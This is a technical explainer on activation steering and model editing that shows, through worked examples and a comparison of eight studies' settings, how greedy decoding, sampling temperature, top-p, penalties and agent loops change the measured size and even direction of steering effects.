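# Why the measured effect of activation steering depends on how text is decoded

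## Steering, editing and decoding explained

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between taking in a text and predicting what comes next. This shifts the output in a chosen direction, for instance towards a topic or away from refusing requests. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built one such vector from the words "Love" and "Hate". Adding it changed their model's continuation of the phrase "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love.

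To measure a shift like that, researchers must choose a decoding procedure, which turns the model's predictions into text. Many steering studies use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Users usually see text sampled partly at random instead, and increasingly they see the output of agents, which are models that call tools, read the results and continue for many steps. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, points out that researchers tune steering almost entirely on single-turn chat prompts, although the same models also run in tool-using loops. It is therefore unclear whether a vector that changes a model's greedy answers will have the same effect when the model samples or acts as an agent.

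### From activations to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands of entries. For every token in the text so far, the model carries a vector of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this vector and from those of earlier tokens, then adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. At the top of the stack the model compares the last token's vector h with a vector uᵢ that belongs to token i of the vocabulary. The inner product zᵢ = ⟨h, uᵢ⟩ is the logit of token i, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

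pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, argues that the model's output is this whole distribution, not a single "best" word, and that choosing a word is a separate decision.

Steering happens earlier, usually at one layer somewhere in the middle of the stack:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, the number that multiplies it. The remaining layers process h′ exactly as they would have processed h, but produce different logits. The vector affects the text only by changing the logits at one token after another, and the decoding procedure then determines how much of that change appears in the text.

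Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, break steering into three steps: pick a concept, compute its vector, add the vector during generation. For the second step Turner and colleagues needed only two prompts, whose activations they subtracted. A single pair is a rather noisy picture of a concept, though, and later methods average over many examples. The researcher collects one set of texts that show the target behaviour and a contrasting set that do not, runs the model on both, and records the activations at the same layer and position:

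v = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set)

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference in means as a widely used estimator. Its crudeness may help when there are few examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction on each half of a small dataset. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. The two directions from a regularised regression on the same items had a similarity of only 0.29.

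Values of the steering strength α are hard to compare across models. Turner and colleagues typically used strengths below 15, whereas the highest strengths in Pinto's experiments range from 13 on one model to 4,096 on another. Researchers also differ on which tokens they steer. Turner and colleagues add the vector at some positions in the text, and a related method they discuss adds it at all of them. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steers only while the model reads the prompt and during the next three decoding steps. After that, the vector can influence the answer only through the opening words and the stored activations of earlier tokens.

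Directional ablation takes a direction out instead of pushing along it. If v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length one, the rule is:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

The product h·v̂ measures how far the activation already points along the direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. In a toy model where h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0), steering with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Ablation has no strength to tune, and the size of the change it makes varies from token to token. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), which credits the technique to Arditi et al. (2024), applies it at every token position and every layer. Covering every layer matters because, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* explains, later layers can write the direction back in if the researcher removes it at only one layer.

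Adding a direction v tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it (ablation) tests whether it is necessary. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, some cases of the behaviour remained after ablation, so the direction accounted for most of the behaviour but not all of it.

### Changing the weights instead

Model editing alters a chosen fact or behaviour by changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed while it runs. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give the example of an edit meant to make a model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. Unlearning also changes the weights, and is meant to remove chosen knowledge. Both are closely related to steering. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, note that the linear parts of a layer compute Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix, h is the incoming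 activation and b is a constant term. Adding αv to the result is the same as adding it to b, so steering shifts every activation by the same amount. A change ΔW to the weight matrix shifts the result by ΔW·h, which depends on the incoming activation.

Either way, the result is a new set of logits, which must be decoded into text before anyone can tell whether the intervention worked. Yang and colleagues found that editing methods with success rates of about 96% under the field's usual test averaged 38.5% when the edited model had to write its own answers. Their stricter test also changed the prompts, the stopping rule and the marking, so the way the text was generated does not explain the whole drop. The problem is worse for unlearning, because a tester who reads one answer per question cannot tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it but rarely outputs it.

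### From probabilities to text

A decoding regime is the procedure that turns next-token probabilities into text, including its settings and stopping rule. An invented example shows how the common regimes differ. A user asks a chat model for a rude poem about their boss, and the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply are 50% for "Sorry", 30% for "Sure", 15% for "Well" and 5% for "Hmm".

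Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, here "Sorry", and does the same at every later step, with no randomness. Aboulalaâ calls it myopic because picking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text, and notes that it tends to get stuck in repetitive loops.

Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so that the model opens with "Sure" in about three replies out of ten. Most systems adjust the distribution before they draw. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

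pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and as T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. In the example, the share of "Sure" falls to 25% at T = 0.5. At T = 2 it is 29%, close to its value at T = 1, because most of the share that "Sorry" loses goes to "Well" and "Hmm".

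Even at a low temperature, every token keeps some probability above zero. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, Aboulalaâ calculates, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Top-p sampling excludes the least probable tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, top-p sampling in the example keeps "Sorry", "Sure" and "Well", which together hold 95%, and drops "Hmm". Top-k sampling is simpler and keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, however the probability is spread.

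Beam search looks more than one token ahead by keeping several partial texts at once. It extends each by one token, retains those with the highest total probability, and repeats this until it returns one of the best, often after correcting for length. Suppose that in the example, the most likely token after "Sorry" is "but", with 40%, and that a comma follows "Sure" with 90%. A beam search that keeps two texts compares 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 with 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and returns "Sure,", while greedy decoding on the same model writes "Sorry but". Beam search is common in translation, but according to Aboulalaâ, builders of conversational systems have largely given it up.

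| Regime | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | "Hmm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
| Top-p sampling, T = 1, p = 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0% |
| Beam search, two texts, two steps | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*How often a reply opens with each token in the invented example (rounded).*

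One model, with no steering whatever, thus opens with "Sure" never, always or about a third of the time.

Developers cannot always choose freely among these rows. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a product page for the Anthropic model that went on sale in June 2026, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, which rules out greedy decoding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for the newer Fable 5.2. Outsiders cannot access the activations of those models. The Qwen3 models are more relevant to steering because their weights are public and researchers do steer them. Qwen's *Quickstart* recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 when Qwen3 is set to reason before it answers, and warns against greedy decoding in that mode because it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions".

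### Scores without free text, and runs that feed back

Some measurements don't involve generating text. In logit scoring, the researcher compares the model's probabilities for a few candidate answers. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) uses this method for multiple-choice questions, taking whichever of the letters A to D has the highest log-probability. A finer-grained score is the logit margin, which is the target token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. For "Sure" in the example, the margin is ln 0.30 − ln 0.50, or about −0.5. When the margin is negative, greedy decoding will pick another token instead of the target.

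Teacher forcing extends this kind of scoring to whole answers. The researcher appends a reference answer to the question and feeds both to the model in one pass. At each position, the model predicts the next token from the question and the reference tokens before it, so its later predictions do not depend on its earlier ones, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. If the reference consists of the tokens "Sure" and ",", the model's top prediction for the first token might be "Sorry". The researcher still supplies "Sure", and the model then correctly predicts the comma, so it matches half of the reference. With greedy decoding, it would have written "Sorry but" and matched neither token.

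Teacher forcing comes from training, where models learn to continue correct text rather than their own. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes the concern, known as exposure bias, that a model trained this way never learns to handle its own output, so early mistakes compound when it generates text on its own. A score taken under teacher forcing can't measure this compounding, because the model predicts each token from the reference text instead of from its own earlier output.

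Agents sit at the other extreme. A program called an agent scaffold gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls that the model writes, and appends the results to the text that the model reads next. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) writes the loop down formally. With c for the context, a for the model's step and o for the response of its surroundings, each turn t looks like this:

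aₜ is drawn from π(· | cₜ₋₁), and cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + (aₜ, oₜ)

The symbol π stands for the model together with its decoding regime. A single step may contain reasoning and several tool calls. A rollout is one complete run, which ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches its turn limit, so its length is also random. Two rollouts of the same model on the same task can soon contain entirely different text, for example if a reply that opens with "Sure" leads to a web search and one that opens with "Sorry" ends the run.

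### What changes when the regime changes

Switching decoding regimes can change the rule for choosing tokens, the number of samples, and the context the model reads. Studies often change more than one of these at once, which makes their results hard to interpret.

The rule is the part that the table above varies: greedy decoding, a temperature, a top-p cut-off, a beam.

The number of samples per prompt is a separate choice from the decoding rule. Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, so repeating it adds nothing. With sampling, more answers per prompt make the estimated average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. However, they raise any score that counts a prompt when at least one answer shows the behaviour. If each answer has a 30% chance of being "Sure", the chance of at least one "Sure" in five samples is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. *Intertemporal Preference Steering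 in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) checks its greedy results with five samples per prompt at temperature 0.8, which changes both the decoding rule and the number of samples.

The context is everything the model can read when it predicts a token. Teacher forcing replaces part of the context with a reference answer, and an agent scaffold adds instructions, tool descriptions and tool results. Even when the prompt is fixed, the context can change after the first token, because a different decoding rule can choose a different first token, which the model then reads when it predicts the second. The first token of the answer is therefore the only point where a score reflects the decoding rule without also reflecting changes in context.

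The measured effect of an intervention is the behaviour of the steered model minus the behaviour of the unsteered model under the same regime. Writing B(R, α) for the average score of some behaviour under regime R at steering strength α:

Δ(R, α) = B(R, α) − B(R, 0)

For ablation, editing or unlearning, the second term comes from the original model. R must be the same on both sides, which is easy to overlook, and a mismatch can cause a large error. In the invented example, comparing greedy answers from the plain model with sampled answers from the steered one would show a 30-percentage-point rise in replies opening with "Sure" even if the vector did nothing. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* avoids this by using the same generation settings for its base, finetuned and steered models within each benchmark.

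A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, so a matched baseline does not show that the particular direction mattered. To test this, researchers repeat the experiment with a random vector of equal length, called the random-direction control. Pinto runs at least five of these controls for each combination of model and behaviour, in both chat and the agent scaffold. An effect carries over from greedy decoding to sampling, or from chat to an agent, to the extent that Δ stays the same when researchers change R but keep the vector, layer and α fixed.

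## What steering studies report about their decoding

The table below lists the decoding settings of eight steering studies from 2023 to October 2026. Because these are only a selection of studies, the table shows how widely practice varies but not how common each choice is.

Three of the studies appeared in the previous section. Turner and colleagues built the "Love" and "Hate" vector. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* tests whether language vectors help a model with questions about local culture. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a vector that makes a model ask for clarification instead of answering. The other five studies are new here. *AxBench* (2025) compares steering methods on 500 concepts. Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, push a model towards correct answers to factual questions. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*,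 make small models reason step by step by altering the stored record of the prompt that the model uses when it generates later tokens. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steer a model towards either copying an answer from its prompt or recalling one from training. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, give more weight to the example texts that best express a concept.

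| Study | Date | Rule | Temperature | Top-p | Penalty | Samples per prompt | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 2023 | Sampling | 1.0 | 0.3 | Frequency, 1.0 | 3 (demonstrations) | – |
| *AxBench* | Jan 2025 | Sampling | – | – | – | – | 128 |
| Chang and Yasin | May 2025 | Greedy | n/a | n/a | – | 1 | – |
| Belitsky and colleagues, main runs | July 2025 | Greedy | n/a | n/a | – | 1 | – |
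| Belitsky and colleagues, second run | July 2025 | Sampling | Model's default, else 0.6 | Model's default, else 0.9 | – | 5 | – |
| Farahani and colleagues | Jan 2026 | Greedy | n/a | n/a | – | 1 | – |
| *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* | May 2026 | Greedy | n/a | n/a | – | 1 | 1 or 32 |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | Aug 2026 | Greedy | n/a | n/a | – | 1 | – |
| Dixon and colleagues | Oct 2026 | Sampling | 1.0 | 0.3 | Repetition, 1.2 | – | 32 or 50 |

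*Settings for the steered text. A dash means that the study's description of its decoding gives no value; "n/a" marks settings that do not apply to greedy decoding.*

Some of the gaps in reported decoding settings matter. The set-up section of *AxBench* gives ten instructions per concept, 14 steering strengths and a limit of 128 tokens, but no temperature for the steered model. The paper does report a temperature of 1.0, but for GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training examples and scored the answers. Belitsky and colleagues sampled with each model's default settings, so the temperature may differ between models in the same table of results. They ran their comparison method, ordinary activation steering, only under greedy decoding.

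A study can report its decoding settings in full and still compare results produced under different settings. Turner and colleagues report a toxicity score of 0.112 for their steered model, against 0.122 for the best rival method. They took the rival's score from an earlier paper and state that the outside figures came from runs with a top-p of 1.0 and no frequency penalty. Part of the 8% advantage could therefore come from the decoding settings.

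### The case for greedy decoding

Researchers who use greedy decoding do so to make outputs reproducible and to attribute changes in them to steering. Chang and Yasin want "a single, reproducible output" for each prompt and steering configuration. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* notes that sampling can "obscure whether performance changes are caused by the intervention or by decoding randomness". Farahani and colleagues want any change to be "solely due to the causal intervention", and *From Behavior to Mechanism* states that with greedy decoding, "any difference between outputs is due to α alone".

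Sampling noise is a reasonable worry when effects are small. The best gain in the SemEval study was 1.5 percentage points, for a single region. If a researcher samples one answer to each of 50 prompts and 40% of the answers show the behaviour, sampling randomness alone gives a standard error of up to 7 points. Sampling ten answers per prompt would reduce this to about 2 points.

The other problem is that greedy decoding measures a different quantity from sampling, and more runs can't fix that. Greedy decoding picks only the most probable next token at each step, while users of a sampled model also see less probable ones. Suppose that in the invented example from the previous section, a vector raises "Sure" from 30% to 40% and lowers "Sorry" from 50% to 45%. Greedy decoding still picks "Sorry" every time, so the measured effect is zero. Under sampling at temperature 1, ten more replies in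 every hundred would open with "Sure".

With greedy decoding and a perfectly repeatable machine, a difference between two outputs must come from the intervention, but not necessarily from the meaning of the vector. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction from the model's activations changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other. The behaviour under study barely changed, going from 21 to 19 answers in the first half and staying the same in the second. Almost any disturbance will change some word in a greedy answer, and everything after that word may then differ. A change in the text is therefore weak evidence about a particular vector, and a random-direction control is as necessary under greedy decoding as under sampling.

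Greedy decoding can make an intervention look more effective than it is, depending on how the researcher picks the prompts. Chang and Yasin ran their unsteered model on 500 factual questions and kept the 260 that it got wrong. Greedy decoding gives the same answer each time, so the unsteered model scores 0% on those 260 questions by construction. With their better steering method, the model answered 34 of them (13.1%) fully correctly. However, the unsteered model may have ranked some correct answers just below a wrong one, in which case a disturbance with no factual content could also have produced a few correct answers. Sampling from the unsteered model would probably produce some too. The researchers also gave the steered model an advantage by trying five steering configurations per question and keeping the one that scored best on a mix of fluency and overlap with the reference answer.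 The table correctly lists one sample per prompt, but each steered answer is the best of five attempts. Chang and Yasin leave tests with sampling to future work.

### Greedy decoding is not always repeatable

Even greedy decoding is not always reproducible, because computers round numbers. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.008. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each result rounds back to 1. A language model does a huge number of such additions, and their order depends on the hardware and on how the software splits up the work.

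The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another set-up it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word and the answers diverged from there. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a similar case in which the same sentence ends in "eggs" on one run and "butter" on the next, and adds that a new driver or library version can also change results.

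On a shared server, other people's requests may affect a model's output. The server processes several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a model can therefore return slightly different logits for the same prompt "even under greedy decoding". Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because greedy decoding draws no random numbers.

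Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, where the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, it was zero. Two ordinary chat models varied much less in BF16, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points on AIME'24 and below 1 point on another mathematics benchmark. Reasoning models write far longer answers, so an early difference can grow larger, and their two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

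Most of the studies in the table steer ordinary chat models and ask for fairly short answers, so the smaller figures are the better guide. But a spread of one or two points is about as large as the best regional gain in the SemEval study. Rounding should affect that study's multiple-choice scores less, because the model produces only one token and an early difference cannot build up. For longer answers, a researcher who uses different batch sizes for the steered and unsteered models could mistake rounding for a small steering effect.

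### When top-p turns sampling into greedy decoding

Turner and colleagues and Dixon and colleagues both report a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.3. A temperature of 1.0 alone would mean sampling from the model's full, unaltered distribution, but top-p restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, stopping once their combined probability reaches 0.3. Whenever the most probable token has a probability of 0.3 or more, it is the only option, so the result at that step is identical to greedy decoding.

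In the invented example, "Sorry" has a probability of 50%, so a top-p of 0.3 makes every reply open with "Sorry". Raising the temperature to 2 would not change this. Software usually applies the temperature before the top-p cut, and "Sorry" would still have a probability of 38%, which is enough to exclude every other token. The choice is random only when the most likely token has a probability below 30%. If the leading tokens had 20%, 15% and 10%, top-p would keep the first two and choose between them at 57% and 43%. The top-k limit of 50 that Dixon and colleagues also set would rarely remove any more tokens.

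Turner and colleagues (2023) noticed that their top-p was unusual. They had fixed their settings before the experiments began, and afterwards asked an outside researcher, who did not know the values, to find the best settings for the unsteered model, GPT-2-XL. The researcher chose a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.5. Turner and colleagues repeated their qualitative demonstrations with these values and found that all of them still worked. This check is useful but narrow, because the second setting is also close to greedy decoding wherever one token is much more likely than the rest. In the invented example, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability of "Sorry" to 63%, which is above the new cut-off of 0.5, so every reply would still open with "Sorry".

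A low top-p also undermines the matched baseline. Dixon and colleagues note that steering vectors can reduce a model's confidence in its output. If a vector lowers the top token's probability from 35% to 25%, then under the same top-p of 0.3 the unsteered model decodes greedily at that step, while the steered model samples from more than one token. Some of the measured change would then come from the added randomness. A study could detect this by counting the steps at which top-p keeps more than one token, with and without steering.

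### How penalties hide repetition

Penalties make a model less likely to reuse tokens. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each time the token has already appeared. Turner and colleagues used a value of 1.0, so a token that has appeared three times loses 3 from its logit, which cuts its odds against an unused token by a factor of about 20. A repetition penalty usually divides a used token's logit by a set number if the logit is positive and multiplies it by that number if the logit is negative. Dixon and colleagues used 1.2, which lowers a logit of 12 to 10 and cuts the odds by a factor of about 7. Both kinds of penalty also affect greedy decoding, since they can change which token has the highest logit.

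Repetition is a common sign that steering is too strong, and a repetition penalty can hide it. Belitsky and colleagues tried to steer a small model to lay out a strategy before solving a problem. Half of the answers repeated the opening label "Strategy:" in a loop, and they suggest the steering may have been too strong. A penalty would make each further "Strategy:" less likely until the model wrote something else, so the text would look better even though the vector disturbed the model just as much.

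Penalties can also hide an effect that researchers want to see. A steering vector for weddings should make the word "wedding" more likely throughout a text, but a frequency penalty makes it less likely after each use, so a count of wedding words reflects both.

Many studies check for damage by computing perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. If they compute it on text that the steered model generated under a penalty, they measure only the damage that remains with the penalty in place. Dixon and colleagues report both this kind of perplexity and tests that don't require the model to generate free text, and the results can differ. When one of their methods suppressed toxicity in a Llama model, the perplexity of the generated text rose only from 25.1 to 27.8, but accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 28%, close to the 25%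 expected from guessing. The penalty may not explain why the text still looked fluent, because a model can lose knowledge and keep its grammar. Repeating the generation without the penalty would test whether the penalty kept the text fluent.

A short token limit can also hide repetition, because a loop that starts at the sixtieth token never appears in a 50-token answer. It can cut off the steered behaviour too. The steered models of Belitsky and colleagues wrote between 225 and 329 tokens on average, more than any limit in the table.

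## Why the decoding rule changes the measured effect

The decoding rule affects how much a change in the logits changes the text. This is easiest to see when the model chooses between only two tokens, such as the target "Sure" and the alternative "Sorry".

### A choice between two tokens

Let m be the logit margin, here the logit of "Sure" minus that of "Sorry", and suppose that steering adds δ to it. With two tokens, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. Sampling at temperature T picks the target with probability p = σ(m/T) without steering and σ((m + δ)/T) with it. Greedy decoding picks the target whenever the margin is positive, so a positive δ changes its choice only if the margin starts below zero and ends above it. Averaged over a set of prompts, the two effects are:

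greedy effect = share of prompts with a margin between −δ and 0

sampling effect = average of σ((m + δ)/T) − σ(m/T)

If δ is small compared with T, the sampling effect is approximately:

sampling effect ≈ (δ/T) × average of p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and shrinks towards zero as one becomes much more likely than the other. Every prompt therefore contributes to the effect under sampling, and prompts where the tokens are about equally likely contribute the most. Under greedy decoding, only the few prompts where steering changes which token is more likely contribute, and each counts as a full switch from one token to the other.

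Two invented sets of three prompts show how far apart the results can be. In both, steering adds δ = 1 to every margin.

| Margins before steering | Greedy | Sampling, T = 0.5 | Sampling, T = 1 | Sampling, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −0.5, +2 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| −3, −2, +2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

*Average increase in the share of answers that use the target token.*

In the first set, steering moves the middle prompt's margin from −0.5 to 0.5, so the greedy output switches to the target on one prompt in three, an effect of 33 points. With sampling at T = 1, the target's probability rises from 38% to 62% on that prompt and by 7 points on each of the other two. The average effect is 13 points, less than half the greedy figure. In the second set, no margin crosses zero, so greedy decoding shows no effect, while sampling at T = 1 shows a rise of 10 points.

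As the temperature approaches zero, the effect measured under sampling approaches the effect under greedy decoding. In the first set, it rises each time the temperature is halved. In the second, it rises slightly as the temperature drops from T = 2 to T = 1, then falls towards zero. So no fixed factor converts a greedy result into a sampled one, because the conversion depends on where the margins lie, which few studies report.

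Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding random noise to each margin and then decoding greedily, if the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with scale T. If the prompts' margins are spread evenly over a wide range around zero, the noise moves as many prompts into the band between −δ and 0 as it moves out, so greedy decoding and sampling give the same average effect. If many margins lie just below zero, greedy decoding overstates the effect users would see with sampling. In the extreme case where every margin is −0.5, a shift of δ = 1 produces an effect of 100 percentage points under greedy decoding and 24 under sampling at T = 1.

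Sampling at temperature 1 also represents the model's predictions more faithfully than greedy decoding does. Aboulalaâ points out that sampling each token in turn from the model's unaltered probabilities exactly reproduces its distribution over whole texts. If the most probable word has a probability of 45%, sampling writes it 45% of the time, while greedy decoding over-represents it by writing it every time.

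### Does steering add a constant to the margin?

The derivation assumes that a vector adds the same δ to every margin. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a similar assumption in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of a certain personality, such as a psychopathic one, and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from the logits. Their formula adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each unit of steering strength. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which equals the margin when there are only two tokens. The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

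The formula also adds an amount that grows with the number of example answers in the prompt. Context therefore moves the margin too, so the same vector may change a greedy answer after 50 examples but not after five. When "Yes" and "No" become equally likely, a greedy answer switches all at once, while the share of "Yes" under sampling keeps rising smoothly.

The shift is constant only over a limited range of steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues found a constant shift at strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personalities and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others. Beyond some strength, more steering no longer reliably increased the behaviour. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared the probabilities of whole answers for and against a concept. The log-odds rose in a straight line at low strengths, then flattened out.

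Bigelow and colleagues also fitted their formula to averages over many questions, and individual prompts are less regular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering vectors that work on average but have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. If δ varies in this way, the effect measured under greedy decoding is the share of prompts whose answers switch to the target minus the share whose answers switch away from it. A result near zero may mean that the vector does nothing, or that it changes many answers in both directions.

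### How steering strength acts on the whole vocabulary

Real models assign probabilities to far more than two tokens. The running example has four: "Sorry" (50%), "Sure" (30%), "Well" (15%) and "Hmm" (5%). If steering adds 0.6 to the logit of "Sure" alone, its probability rises only from 30% to 44%, but that makes it the most probable token, so greedy decoding picks it every time. With more than two tokens, greedy decoding can switch to a token that most sampled replies still don't use.

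Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens to all the tokens as the steering strength α increases. They studied difference-of-means vectors. Each token z has a score M(z), the average of ln p(z) after texts that show the concept minus the average after the contrasting texts. A token that is more common after texts about the concept has a positive score. In their model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and rescales:

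p(z, α) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

For any two tokens a and b, this adds α(M(a) − M(b)) to the margin, which is the δ of the two-token case. The formula also gives the rate at which a token's probability changes:

dp(z, α)/dα = p(z, α) × (M(z) − M̄)

M̄ is the average score over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. With two tokens, the right-hand side becomes p(1 − p) times the difference between their scores, which matches the approximation above.

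As steering gets stronger, a token gains probability as long as its score is above the average. But steering also raises the average, because it shifts probability towards high-scoring tokens, and the average eventually overtakes all but the highest scores. The probability of most tokens therefore rises to a peak and then falls, a pattern that Taimeskhanov and colleagues call a "bump", while the probability of the highest-scoring tokens keeps rising. Tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower steering strengths than related ones.

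To see this in the running example, suppose the scores are −1 for "Sorry", 0 for "Well", 1 for "Sure" and 2 for "Hmm".

| Strength α | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" | "Hmm" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | "Sorry" |
| 1 | 12% | 54% | 10% | 24% | "Sure" |
| 2 | 1% | 43% | 3% | 53% | "Hmm" |
| 3 | 0% | 23% | 1% | 76% | "Hmm" |

*Probabilities at temperature 1 under the formula above, with invented scores (rounded).*

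At four increasing steering strengths, starting from zero, the share of replies that open with "Sure" is 30%, 54%, 43% and 23% with sampling, and 0%, 100%, 0% and 0% with greedy decoding. At a strength of 2, steering still raises the share by 13 points with sampling but doesn't change it with greedy decoding. At a strength of 3, steering lowers the share by 7 points with sampling and again doesn't change it with greedy decoding. The decoding rule can therefore change the direction of the measured effect as well as its size.

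The total probability of the concept follows a simpler pattern. In the table, "Sure" and "Hmm" have positive scores, and their combined probability rises from 35% to 78%, 96% and 99% as steering strength increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their model the total always rises with strength along an S-shaped curve. The measured effect therefore depends on whether a study counts one token or everything that expresses the concept.

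Their proofs make the strong assumptions that the vocabulary splits into separate groups, one for each concept, and that each context contains tokens from only one group. They also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and that the vector acts on the final representation, with no further layers to transform it. The authors accept that the single-concept contexts are unrealistic. The theorems also describe only one prediction in one context, as Pinto notes before comparing measured curves in chat and agents, and they contain no decoding step.

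Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that in real transformers, the logits depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt, when the steering strength is very high. These models rescale their activations before computing the logits, so a strong enough vector outweighs everything else. This may be why the log-odds flattened out in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on 11 models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. The probabilities of individual tokens showed the predicted bump across models and concepts. To estimate the total probability of a concept, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used another model to classify whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, the most probable token became a full stop or a dash, and the text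 degenerated. In another, steering towards "evil" first produced words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model misclassified as evil. This made the curve rise early, and a stricter judging prompt removed most of that rise.

Sampling can also miss an effect when the behaviour is rare. If steering raises the chance that a concept appears in a completion from 0.01% to 0.1%, a tenfold increase, a researcher who samples 384 completions would still expect fewer than one to contain it. Drawing more samples would reveal the effect, whereas repeating greedy decoding would produce the same completion each time.

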